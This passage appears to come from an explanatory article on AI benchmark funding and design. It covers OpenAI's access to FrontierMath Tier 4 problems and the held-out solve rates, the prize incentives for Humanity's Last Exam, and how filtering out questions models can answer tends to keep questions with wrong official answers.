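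A later result partly tests whether the access helped. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). These numbers are very small, but memorised solutions would have produced the opposite pattern. OpenAI could still have gained a subtler advantage from knowing what kind of mathematics the test contains, which would help with both sets.

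Without OpenAI's money, FrontierMath might have been much smaller or not existed at all. Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders. If several competing companies or a government paid for a test, no single company would get special access, but somebody would have to organise it before scores on the current tests reached the ceiling.

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, which led the work on Humanity's Last Exam, increased the number of questions differently, by offering question writers a $500,000 prize pool and a chance to be named as an author of the paper. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Across the 2,500 questions in the finished exam, the prizes come to an average of $200 per question, which is cheap for expert work. Most contributors must have been working for the authorship, for a chance at a prize, or for fun.

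To make the exam hard, the organisers first tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. This filter also keeps questions whose official answers are wrong, because the models' answers won't match them. Suppose 10% of the submitted questions have wrong answers, and models can solve 70% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the filter keeps all 10 bad questions but only 27 of the 90 good ones, so 27% of the remaining 37 questions are bad. These numbers are invented, but they show how the exam could have ended up with as many disputed answers as FutureHouse found in its chemistry and biology questions, even if most of the writers were careful. A sponsor who pays for questions that models can't answer also has to pay people to check the official answers.
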